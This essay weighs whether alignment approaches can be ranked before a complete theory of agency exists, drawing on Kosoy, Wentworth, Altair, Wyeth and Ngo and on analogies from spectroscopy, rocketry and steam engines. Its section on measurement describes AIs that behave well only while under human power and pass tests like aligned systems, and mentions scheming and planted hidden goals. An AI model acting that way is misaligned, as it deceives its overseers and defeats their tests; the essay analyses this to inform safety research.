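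The explanation she has in mind was useful long before it was complete. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius used measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat to calculate that doubling it in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C. Climate scientists now think 2.5 to 4 °C is likely. His figure was too high, and clouds are still a large source of uncertainty, but he had identified a mechanism and roughly how much it mattered. The comparison is therefore a good argument for having some theory, but it only weakly supports the claim that the theory must be finished.

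Scientists have often extrapolated from patterns they couldn't explain, with mixed results. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of four lines in the light from hydrogen. In nanometres, it is

λ = 364.6 × n² / (n² − 4),

where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. The formula also fitted further lines, with larger values of n, in the ultraviolet. Nobody knew why until Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913.

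An 18th-century formula for the planets looked just as good. It adds 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then divides by 10. The results are close to the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, except that there was no known planet at 2.8. The formula gives 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap at 2.8. But in 1846 astronomers found Neptune at 30.1, while the formula gives 38.8.

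By 1845 the planetary formula had passed two tests outside its original data, so its users had about as much reason to trust it as Balmer's readers had to trust his. This supports Kosoy's claim that people can't tell in advance which patterns will last. But astronomers already had Newton's theory of gravity, which was as settled as any theory of the time, and it didn't help because it doesn't determine where planets form. So a finished theory may be irrelevant to the trend people want to extrapolate.

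Patterns seen in smaller AI models sometimes continue in larger ones and sometimes don't, and GPT-4 showed both. OpenAI used training runs with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation to accurately predict how well it would predict unseen computer code. But on a test of whether someone's bet had been sensible given the odds, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did very well. Deceiving users is probably more like the betting test, because it is one particular behaviour, while the code score is an average over a huge number of predictions.

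The missing theory may not be a theory of agents. AISI wants a theory of training that could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, or which training settings would make it more likely to behave harmfully, early enough for someone to intervene. A definition of an agent would not provide those forecasts. Kosoy partly agrees. To judge deep learning systems, she would like to combine her theory with a theory of deep learning, which doesn't exist yet. Without one, she would use conjectures about deep learning or reason by analogy from simpler algorithms that mathematicians understand.

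Kosoy also wants experiments, ideally ones that theorists suggest and then have to explain. For example, a theory might predict that almost all learning systems misapply their training in a certain way. If real systems then did so, a company would find it much harder to treat the fault as a quirk that it could easily fix. She also allows that the theory might show that everything is fine. But she thinks theory has fallen behind experiment, so she would have the next researcher work on theory.

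### Premise 3: Researchers don't have the right frames

Wentworth criticizes the concepts researchers use in both theory and experiments. In *The Plan*, an essay from December 2021, he wrote that people are "fundamentally confused" about agency and alignment because they lack the right frames. In his view, they don't know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to break the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he thinks there are strong arguments that most current answers won't carry over to new kinds of system.

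He contrasts this with putting a satellite into orbit. Engineers know the main subproblems and which approximations are good enough, and they are confident that the same will be true of the next satellite. For instance, they have to allow for air resistance during launch but can ignore Jupiter's gravity. Alignment researchers know some ways a system could go wrong, but not which ones need their attention and which will mostly resolve without it.

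Wentworth's other comparison, about how to make progress, is with the move from medieval castles to skyscrapers. That required advances in materials and structural engineering rather than taller and taller stone towers, and most of the useful experiments were on metals, columns and beams. He would build an occasional tower to check that the theory worked. He isn't against engineering, and points out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

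Medieval builders got a long way without a theory of structures. They took the proportions of one cathedral and scaled them up for the next. This mostly worked because the stone in a cathedral carries a small fraction of the load that would crush it, so whether the building stands depends mainly on its shape and hardly at all on its size. Engineers only understood this much later, and the builders couldn't tell how far their rules would take them. At Beauvais in northern France, part of the highest vault anyone had attempted fell down in 1284, 12 years after they finished it. Practice with stone proportions also wouldn't have led them to a steel frame.

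Wentworth's example from AI is modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living things to divide into fairly separate parts. A curve fitted to measurements of modularity in many networks would probably predict very well until an engineer tried something unlike any of them. Someone who knew why modularity arises could apply that explanation to the new case. Wentworth says such understanding doesn't always require formal mathematics, but for questions like this one he expects it to look much like a proof.

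Leike and colleagues use satellites to argue the opposite. Physicists still haven't unified gravity with the other forces, but they know enough to fly to the Moon and build GPS satellites. Leike and colleagues likewise want a method that works well enough in practice, and would settle for justified confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

GPS only partly supports this argument. Because of relativity, the satellites' clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground if engineers didn't correct for it. Light travels about 11 km in 38 microseconds, so the distances that receivers measure would soon be useless. Engineers needed a deep theory of the part of physics that affects clocks, but not one that unified all the forces. If alignment is similar, people need a good theory of whichever parts of agency affect an AI's goals, and Wentworth argues that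 nobody knows which parts those are.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also says that AI systems have "hopelessly outpaced" the best scientific theories of learning and intelligence, but it is less pessimistic about existing frameworks. It describes reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, as a good candidate for a complete paradigm for the science of agents, once researchers drop some habits, such as modelling environments much more carefully than agents.

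One of Wyeth's critics thinks AI safety is about as advanced as rocketry was when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite. The critic meant that most of the science is still to be done. But the rocket equation was already enough to rank some approaches. According to the equation, a rocket must weigh e^(v/u) times as much at lift-off as when its fuel runs out, where v is the speed it has to gain and u is the speed of its exhaust.

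Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust moves at about 0.8 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh more than 100,000 times as much at the start as at the end. For liquid hydrogen and oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, the ratio is about 8.5. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen and oxygen in his 1903 paper, decades before anyone could build such an engine.

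Alignment researchers have nothing as good as this equation, so Wentworth may well be right about the state of the field. He expected researchers to go from not knowing what to ask to having a general roadmap and tools within about five years. Those five years are now ending. His work with Lorell on natural latents is a step in that direction, but researchers still disagree about whether they are confused.

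### Premise 4: People will find the theory by studying agents for their own sake

The theory can come first only if people can find it without already working on the approaches it is supposed to compare. Even people who want the theory disagree about whether that is possible, as several did in the comments on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between three researchers.

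Altair sees agent foundations as connected to alignment by history and motivation, since people entered the field because they cared about alignment. But he thinks the research should treat agents as a subject in its own right. He compares its researchers to climate scientists, who may choose a problem because the answer could help people deal with climate change, but spend most of the working day trying to understand the climate. Similarly, he would ask how stable goals are and whether a system can pursue a goal strongly but within limits, and he would leave the question of what humans want to another field.

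A commenter called aysja wants more people puzzling about agency and fewer working backward from a particular goal in alignment. Aysja argues that nobody yet knows which concepts matter, so an early focus on narrow problems would push everyone's thinking in the same direction and hide surprises. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday explored with open-ended curiosity before they had their theories, and might not have done so if they had needed to show a clear path to impact. Once the foundation is stronger, aysja would be happy to see plenty of work on concrete problems.

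Thomas Kwa was disappointed that the dialogue was mostly about mentorship and grants. He thought a paradigm is established only when researchers with many viewpoints work out which problems are important and try many approaches, until one solves many of the problems. He suggested starting with two problems: defining a goal with limited scope, which humans have all the time and which might help with corrigibility, and finding a model of agents that has the good properties of logical inductors and some others. He asked whether any existing framework had solved enough problems to justify its complexity, and guessed that none had.

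In a 2024 dialogue with Elizabeth, Altair said he expected a paradigm to arrive when somebody published a framework and everyone who read it recognized it as right. He thinks this is largely what happened with Turing machines and information theory. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was already making anyone less confused, he said no.

The history of Turing machines fits both accounts. Turing was working on David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. Church had already proposed a definition of such procedures, which Kurt Gödel found unconvincing, but Turing's equivalent definition persuaded Gödel. So several people tried different approaches to one important problem, as Kwa recommends, and readers recognized the best answer when they saw it. Shannon is not an ideal example for aysja either, since he worked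 for a telephone company and was trying to find out how much information a channel could carry.

Wentworth would side with Altair and aysja about generality. He thinks MIRI made slow progress partly because it asked primarily how to build an AI with certain guarantees, and only secondarily how agents in general work, including cats, markets and bacteria. He writes that nobody who wanted to know how a bacterium makes decisions would begin with MIRI's proof-based decision theories. He expects a more general theory to be easier to find, because researchers can check it against all these existing agents.

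Wentworth and Altair disagree about the role of experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that he finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. Wentworth wants to build what he calls a thermometer for abstractions, a tool that reliably measures which concepts a system uses, because new instruments tend to let people investigate questions they could previously only argue about. Some of Altair's readers objected that mathematicians can prove theorems about agents without finding out whether real AI systems resemble those agents.

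Wyeth thinks it is a strategic mistake to try to work out what a mind is in order to understand what trust is. Another commenter answered that a mind may change itself, and that people who don't understand minds in general can't tell which parts of it will last. If so, a narrow study of trust might describe a feature that the AI later discards. This is probably the best reason to study agents for their own sake, but it applies only to systems that can rewrite themselves in ways their makers don't control.

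If Kwa is right, people will find the theory partly by working on problems like corrigibility, so they can't leave all of that work until the theory is finished. They also have to decide which problems are important before they have a theory, which takes much the same judgement as deciding which approaches are promising.

### How strong a claim the premises support

Even if all the premises are true, only Kosoy's dilemma requires anything close to a complete theory, because it applies to every aspect of agency that people don't understand. But the dilemma is about whether a finished AI would be aligned. Anyone who accepts it can start ranking approaches now, because it counts against any approach that would leave important parts of a powerful system unexplained. So it can't also be a reason to think that no ranking is justified.

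The argument about extrapolation is a reason to doubt rankings based on how well methods work on current systems. Wentworth ranks strategies on other grounds. He aims for an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them, because he considers that the best outcome. The main alternative that he thought might be easier, and that had no flaw he knew of that would probably be fatal, was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time.

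Kosoy can order her own designs by how much they assume about the user. One assumes that the user's most likely action is the best one. The shared-keyboard design assumes only that the user avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action, and a later design makes still weaker assumptions. Kosoy can make these comparisons while most of her theory is still missing, and they give reasons to prefer one design to another, though they don't establish which is most likely to succeed.

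So the premises would support the middle form of the claim, that rankings are unreliable until researchers have the right concepts and can explain the trends they rely on. That requires much less than a finished theory, since Arrhenius and Tsiolkovsky both met these conditions for their own questions without one.

Kosoy and Wentworth both accept the weak form, that theory should have priority now, and Wentworth expects almost all the gains to come from becoming less confused. But even if they are right about the value of a theory, they could be wrong to give it priority, because agency may not have a theory of the kind they are looking for.

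## Whether agency can have a theory of this kind

Anyone who wants a finished theory of agency before ranking alignment approaches assumes that agency can have one. In 2018 Richard Ngo named the mindset behind this assumption "realism about rationality". Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality*, which traces the resulting dispute, quotes his definition of it as the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness".

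In 2018 Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to have. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write down an equation for a beetle's fitness in terms of its legs, jaws and appetite, because it depends on nearly everything about the beetle and where it lives. Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically", as he wrote in a comment under Altair's *Agent foundations*, and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

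### Agency as computation

Kosoy expects agency to have a simple mathematical theory, as probability and computational complexity do. She argues from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. We should expect a fairly simple theory of planets but not a simple formula for the coastline of Africa, because it takes a lot of information to single out Africa from all possible continents. Human intelligence is like Africa, since it is full of accidents of evolution. But Kosoy thinks intelligence in general is even more fundamental than physics, because people use it to find the laws of physics.

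Ngo answered that people also use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, which is much simpler than mathematics. He seems right that a tool needn't be simpler than the things people do with it. Kosoy can still say that a general theory leaves out the details of particular cases. That is a reason to expect the theory of agents to be simpler than a full description of any one agent, but the theory could still be far messier than probability theory.

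Altair compares agency with computation for a different reason, which is that neither depends on what a system is made of. A computer can consist of transistors, brass gears or a clerk with a pencil, so researchers can prove theorems about computation without studying any particular material. *Agent foundations* argues that the same goes for agents, and that researchers can therefore make progress by thought and proof. Altair thinks that decades of living among agents and many discussions with other researchers have given him all the data he needs. Chemistry is different, because everyday observations leave far too many possible theories of matter.

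Altair doesn't think people can work everything out from nothing. He thinks Archimedes couldn't have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have pointed him toward the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have if they had thought the world depended on it. He also points out that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers.

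Some of Altair's historical examples support his case less than he suggests. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but two readers pointed out that Turing was trying to answer Hilbert's question about logic. Turing still didn't need experiments, but he had a precise question and could tell when he had answered it. Altair admits that people in his field aren't yet sure which mathematical objects to study. He also says that nuclear physicists got their first chain reactions mostly right on the first try, but Enrico Fermi's team built and measured around 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the first reactor ran in 1942.

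An anonymous reader who replied to Altair's essay suspects that computation is a one-off, famous among the many intuitive ideas people have tried to formalize because it went so well. The reader sees a similar selection effect in stories about pure mathematics that turned out to describe the world, because hardly anyone tells stories about the much larger amount that never did. One example is a theory from the 1860s that atoms were knotted whirls in the ether, a fluid that supposedly filled all space. The theory neatly explained why atoms were stable and came in distinct types, and Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots partly because of it, but the ether does not exist.

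The reader also thinks Altair has plenty to experiment on, since humans and current AI models are both agents to some extent, and the models are cheap to test. A theory that doesn't apply to either is unlikely to apply to the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. The reader most wants to know which aspects of a mind fit the description of an agent, and doubts that anyone can find this out without new data.

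Aysja replied with a list of ideas that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's concept of velocity at an instant, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be made of an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure that doesn't repeat. Most experiments come to nothing too, and a success rate doesn't measure how valuable the successes are. If one theoretical programme in 200 succeeds, but a success is worth 1,000 ordinary experiments, the average programme is worth five experiments.

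The anonymous reader answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists tested them and threw out the ones that failed. That fairly describes what happened to most of them, but it doesn't refute Aysja's point about value. That point is a good reason to fund research on a theory of agents even if the research will probably fail, though it isn't evidence that such a theory exists. People might sensibly pay for a one-in-200 chance of a great discovery without delaying their other decisions until somebody makes it.

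Altair says that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. In August 2025, after a little over three years of work, he didn't yet have a theory to test.

Wyeth offers a small success. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs, and Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at it too, without extra training. Apparently they are. He also mentions Peter Bloem's finding that practice on a similar task makes a model better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, and it concerns prediction, not goals. More results like these, especially about goals, would greatly strengthen the case for Altair's method.

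The best evidence for the comparison with computation would be separately developed definitions that proved equivalent, as Turing's machines and Church's lambda calculus did. So far the evidence is discouraging. In 1955 Herbert Simon asked for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts from economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy, some about how people decide and others about how they should. After 70 years, nobody has shown that these accounts are equivalent.

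### Agency as life

Wyeth compares confusion about agency to confusion about life. Organisms share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those of thermodynamics, but they survive through a huge variety of mechanisms. In *We are confused about agency*, he expects that agents will likewise tend to solve common problems in similar ways and run into the same hard limits, but he doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, meaning those with limited computing power. Researchers may need different frameworks for different aspects of them.

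A subject like this can still have exact mathematics. Suppose that 1% of the bacteria in a population carry a gene that gives them 1% more descendants in each generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% per generation, so the two groups are equal in size after

ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462

generations. The same calculation works for any gene with a constant advantage of 1% in organisms that reproduce by dividing. But the theory doesn't reveal which genes have that advantage, so biologists have to measure it. Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks agency may well be more like fitness than momentum, and still wants a theory of it, because biologists were much better off with the theory of evolution than without it.

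#### How complicated a good predictor must be

Wyeth says that some of his doubts about an elegant theory come from theoretical computer science. He doesn't go into detail, but a theorem by Legg seems to support him. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves that Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run, has no simple counterpart that a computer can run.

For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, we can build a series it always gets wrong by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, it gets every digit of the series 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0… wrong. The program that generates the series needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor.

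No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces this conflict to Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. A predictor that can eventually learn every series generated by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long, so every simple predictor fails on some simple series. The same argument works when programs have limited time or memory.

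This does not rule out an elegant theory of bounded agents, because a short theory can describe long programs. Legg also gives a predictor that comes close to his limit. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the digits so far. The method takes only a few lines to describe. Nearly all of the predictor's length is a single number, which records how many of the programs will keep producing digits forever and so determines how many the predictor waits for. If n is 1,000, this number takes up about 1,021 bits.

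Kosoy made a similar point about matrix multiplication. The fastest known methods were much more complicated than the school method, but she thought mathematicians might still find and prove the limit on how fast any method could be.

Legg's theorem is more worrying for anyone who wants guarantees about a particular system. He shows that once a predictor is more than moderately complex, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving how powerful it is. So researchers could have a correct general theory of powerful learners and still be unable to prove much about one that somebody has built.

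#### Agents invent theory

Wyeth also doubts that the subject has natural limits, because "agents invent theory". If the airport assistant thinks of a better way to forecast train delays, its method becomes part of how an agent behaves, and a full account of agents would have to cover it. He asks why a theory that includes Bayesian updating should leave out the rest of statistics. Researchers could restrict the theory to what is needed to build a self-improving agent, but he suspects that very little is needed, given how far machine learning has come without much theory.

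A framework for agency could be settled even if agents never stop inventing new methods. People keep inventing algorithms without having to change the definition of a Turing machine. But researchers would need a way to separate the core of agency from everything agents invent. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the core consists of what a mind converges to over time, what determines its ultimate effects, and what survives when it modifies itself. These tests sound sensible, but nobody has shown that they select the same things or that the result would be small enough to call a theory.

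#### How much biologists were missing

Benson-Tilsen accepts that life is perhaps the best comparison for agency, but he thinks it counts against Wyeth. Wyeth had pointed to the large literature on agency, and Benson-Tilsen replied that there was also a large literature on biology before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might have thought the main confusion was over. Even in 1900, biologists didn't know about the networks through which genes switch one another on and off.

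Wyeth wondered whether his standards would have led him to mistake Lamarck's account of how species adapt for a well-developed theory. Lamarck published it in 1809, 50 years before *On the Origin of Species*. Wyeth suspects that today's understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

The comparison with life doesn't necessarily mean that people need less theory, either. Another commenter thinks alignment may require understanding minds much better than evolution and genetics explain organisms. For this commenter, the equivalent in biology would be knowing enough to build simple working mitochondria from scratch.

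Agency would seem more like life if capable AI systems did the same things by very different internal means, or if researchers usually noticed patterns in real systems before they could explain them. Mateusz Bagiński, who thinks the study of agency might resemble the study of complex systems, gives the example of Kleiber's law. An animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its weight, so an animal that weighs 10,000 times as much as another needs only about 1,000 times the energy. Biologists found this pattern decades before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

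### Agency as space and time before Einstein

In a comment to Wyeth, Ngo said that "we are confused about agency" refers to anomalies in expected utility theory. He compared the situation to physics before Einstein. Physicists already had many accurate equations involving space and time, and they could have told anyone who felt confused to concentrate on specific practical problems. Ngo thinks that would have been a mistake, and that researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues to a better framework.

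Wyeth replied that Einstein did start from a specific problem, the fact that light has the same speed for observers moving relative to one another. He also thinks it is unusual, at least outside physics, for one elegant theory to replace another, and sees no particular reason to expect that for bounded agents. Ngo then acknowledged that his advice depends on there being a clean new framework to discover, and said he hadn't realized that this was their main disagreement.

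Anomalies can't settle the matter on their own. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, near the Sun. That planet doesn't exist, and the discrepancy went unexplained until 1915, when Einstein accounted for it with a new theory of gravity. The agent that reasons its way into taking $5 instead of $10 might be like Uranus, in which case researchers can fix the problem by adding something to expected utility theory, or it might be like Mercury, in which case they need a different theory.

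Another of Wyeth's critics argued that a correct theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the bound goes to infinity. Relativity meets the corresponding requirement at low speeds. It combines two speeds u and v in the same direction into

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light. If a passenger walks forward at 1 m/s on a train moving at 50 m/s, the result differs from Newton's 51 m/s by less than one part in a quadrillion. If both speeds are half the speed of light, the result is 0.8c, while Newton's theory gives c.

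Wyeth answered that if there is a clean theory of bounded agents, it should have this property, but that doesn't show there is one. The critic had meant only to illustrate that such connections between theories aren't limited to physics.

The requirement is also easy to meet. One agent might think for b steps and then take the best action it has found. Another might do the same if b is more than a trillion, but otherwise toss a coin. Once b is large enough, both match the ideal agent on any problem solvable with a finite amount of thought, even though the second is useless when b is a trillion or less. Researchers can use the limit to reject some bad theories, but they need other grounds for choosing among the rest. Logical inductors already meet the requirement for beliefs, but they haven't led to an agreed theory of how bounded agents should act.

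Ngo's case would be much stronger if someone found a framework that removed several anomalies at once and predicted something nobody expected. Such a framework might come from his claim in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that agency follows "scale-free" principles, which are the same in large systems as in small ones. He therefore expects alignment researchers to learn a lot from people who study economies, societies and governments, and vice versa. Suppose a rule about how a company's departments bargain also predicted how conflicting goals interact inside a trained network, before anyone had looked. That would be hard to explain if agency were just a collection of unrelated mechanisms.

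### Whether agency is a natural kind

Agency might not be a single thing that a theory could describe. Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category that reflects a division in the world and not just people's interests. Gold is one, because all gold atoms have 79 protons, while weeds are grouped together only because people don't want them where they grow.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice.

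A thermostat shows how judgments about agency can depend on the observer's choices. An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several ways, and whether it causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A thermostat stuck at 20° perfectly achieves the goal of setting the room to 20°, so the observer needs some principle to decide which goals count. A working thermostat is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

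*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three levels of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest level can be genuine agents. This condition might exclude some doubtful cases, but meeting it doesn't prove that a system is an agent. An observer also still has to decide where the system ends before working out how it processes information.

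Some boundaries may be less arbitrary than others. When one of Wyeth's commenters said that the separation between agents exists only in people's models of the world, another replied that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor. Much more information also flows within a person's brain than between two people who exchange comments online. Researchers can measure such differences, and consistently finding them around the systems people call agents would be good evidence that the category isn't just a convenience.

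Agency could have an exact theory even if it depends on a frame. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and physicists have a precise rule for converting one description into the other. Abel and colleagues think a basic science of agency is possible as long as it takes frames into account, but they leave the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. A rule for translating between frames, or a quantity that stayed the same in all of them, would do a lot to answer the objection. If no such rule exists, the choice of frame may be closer to a matter of preference, like whether a gardener considers dandelions weeds.

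Another participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay treats agents as a loose cluster of systems that learn and plan, and doesn't think AI safety needs a precise definition. From a list of candidates, this participant counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and found the idea only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. A rough category like this is enough for studying the dangerous properties of particular systems, but not for proving theorems about all agents.

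There may also be no single ideal that all agents approach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose the traveller can't decide between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, and free breakfast at either place wouldn't settle it. No utility function describes her exactly. If a function gave the two holidays the same score, adding breakfast to one would make her prefer it, and if it gave them different scores, she would already have a preference.

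Suppose a traveller can't rank a holiday by the sea against one in the mountains, even if only one of them includes breakfast. If she accepted every swap she had no objection to, someone could move her from the sea with breakfast to the mountains without it, and then to the sea without it, so she would lose her breakfast and gain nothing. But she can avoid this without ever comparing the sea with the mountains, by swapping only for things she definitely prefers. So the threat of exploitation doesn't force her to maximize expected utility. If AI systems with very different designs and training all lost such gaps in their preferences as they became more capable, that would suggest that agents tend to become expected utility maximizers. If highly capable systems kept the gaps, expected utility would look more like a theory of one type of agent.

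## Whether ranking approaches requires the finished theory

Even if agency has an elegant theory, people may not need it to compare alignment approaches. Whether they do depends on how much they expect a ranking to settle and whether they can measure what they care about.

### What a ranking needs

A ranking needs a target, a measure linked to that target, and enough evidence to order at least some pairs of options. The traveller's target is catching her flight, and her measure is how often each kind of transport arrives in time. If the taxi arrived in time more often than the train over a year of records, and she has no records for a new airport bus, she can rank the taxi above the train and leave the bus out. This is a partial order, whereas a full order would compare every pair of options.

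Partial orders are also common when people care about several things at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares eleven methods of tuning AI models by, among other things, how many models each method has to run, how much computation it takes and how stable it is. ORPO does at least as well as DPO on all three criteria. IPO is more stable than ORPO but takes more computation, so neither is better on every criterion. PPO, which OpenAI used for the first version of ChatGPT, comes last on all three, but the guide recommends it for the highest quality, so it no longer ranks at the bottom if quality is added as a fourth criterion.

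Someone dividing a budget can't leave gaps like these, so they have to bet. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that approach A is better than approach B, and the stakes are the same either way, they should back A even though they may be wrong. The strong form of the claim has to rule out justified bets as well as justified orderings, including comparisons such as Kosoy's ordering of her own designs by how much they assume about the user.

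### The measurement argument

Wentworth gives the best-known reason for thinking that rankings are premature. In *The Plan*, he accepts that people can invent stand-in measures of alignment, but he doesn't expect improving systems on those measures to bring an aligned and powerful AI much closer. A company that measures the wrong things can keep testing changes to its website without becoming profitable, and no reasonable amount of work on extending the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon.

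From a height of 2 km, a glider that covers 50 metres for each metre it sinks flies about 100 km and one that covers 60 flies about 120 km, so range is a good way to rank gliders. But wings need air, and there is almost none above 100 km. To reach the Moon, a craft has to gain speed in a vacuum, which neither glider can do.

Gliders were useful to people with a nearer target, though. The Wright brothers learned to control an aeroplane by flying gliders first. Alignment researchers also have near and far targets. A test of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons measures something the chatbot's developers want to know today, but it is a much weaker guide to what an AI would do if it could outwit them.

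Kosoy's version of the argument concerns systems that know they are being watched. In her view, AI companies call a system aligned when it behaves well enough to be a profitable product. She imagines AIs that do what people want because they know they are in people's power, and stop once they no longer are. Until then, these AIs would score as well as aligned ones. If misaligned systems pass a test as often as aligned ones, its results give no reason to prefer one training method over another, however many times people run it.

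But the measure doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a misaligned system slips up on 1% of tests, independently, and an aligned one never does. The chance that the misaligned system passes 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the argument is strongest when misaligned systems rarely slip, or when people wouldn't recognize their slips.

To get around the problem, Kosoy would want interpretability tools that can detect any unintended motive in an AI's reasoning. She then asks how anyone would know that the tools work if they had neither a theoretical foundation nor another reliable method of measurement. Researchers can try to measure this without a theory by, for instance, deliberately training a hidden goal into a model and checking whether a tool finds it, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

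Anthropic concedes part of this. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the company's measurements of alignment as focusing on relatively surface-level properties. Anthropic considers them sufficient for current chatbots but not for future systems in high-stakes settings, and admits that many of the questions it would like to answer about a model's tendencies are vague or ill-defined. It still calls some research directions promising, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, on the grounds that this activity corresponds to the model's reasoning and is hard for the model to control. That reason doesn't depend on any alignment score, so the measurement argument doesn't directly undermine it.

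### Ranking steam engines before Carnot

Engineers ranked steam engines for decades without a theory of how heat produces motion. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, kept flooding, and coal for their pumping engines had to be imported by sea. When James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton offered a better engine, they and the mine operators needed to know how much coal it saved. Pole's *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (1844) describes how a committee tested two of the older engines at Poldice mine in 1778 to set a standard for comparison.

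Pole credits Watt with the measure engineers then adopted, the "duty" of an engine. It is the number of pounds of water the engine raises one foot for each bushel of coal it burns.

| Date | Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average of 15 engines around Newcastle | 5.6 |
| 1772 | John Smeaton's improved engine | 9.5 |
| 1776 | Watt's engine | 21.6 |
| 1798 | Boulton and Watt's engine at Herland, Cornwall | 27.0 |
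| 1824 | Best engine in the Cornish reports | 43.5 |
| 1835 | Best engine in the Cornish reports | 91.7 |

Watt inspected the Herland engine, pronounced it perfect and said that nobody should expect further improvement. Within 40 years, the best engine had more than three times its duty, the work done per unit of coal. Watt could use duty to rank engines, but not to work out how much better they could get. Engineers can use channel capacity to work out how much a code could still improve.

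Much of the later progress came after 1811, when Cornish mine owners began to sponsor monthly reports on the performance and design of their engines. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, argues that the reports let engineers work out which designs were most promising before there was a theory to guide them. The engineers found that engines worked better with high-pressure steam and with the valve shut early in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way.

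Sadi Carnot published his theory in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. He complained that people understood very little of the theory of steam engines and were still trying to improve the engines "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how far they could be improved, and whether air or some other substance would work better than steam.

Carnot imagined an ideal engine that takes heat from a hot body, passes it to a cold one and produces work. It wastes nothing, so it can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the same heat back. If another engine could get more work out of that heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. The rest would be work from nothing, which Carnot considered impossible. So no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one, whatever substance it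 runs on, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 105 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is about 17%. For steam at 150 °C it is about 26%. Steam at higher pressure is hotter, so the formula helps explain an advantage that Cornish engineers had already measured, and it suggests that still hotter engines could do better.

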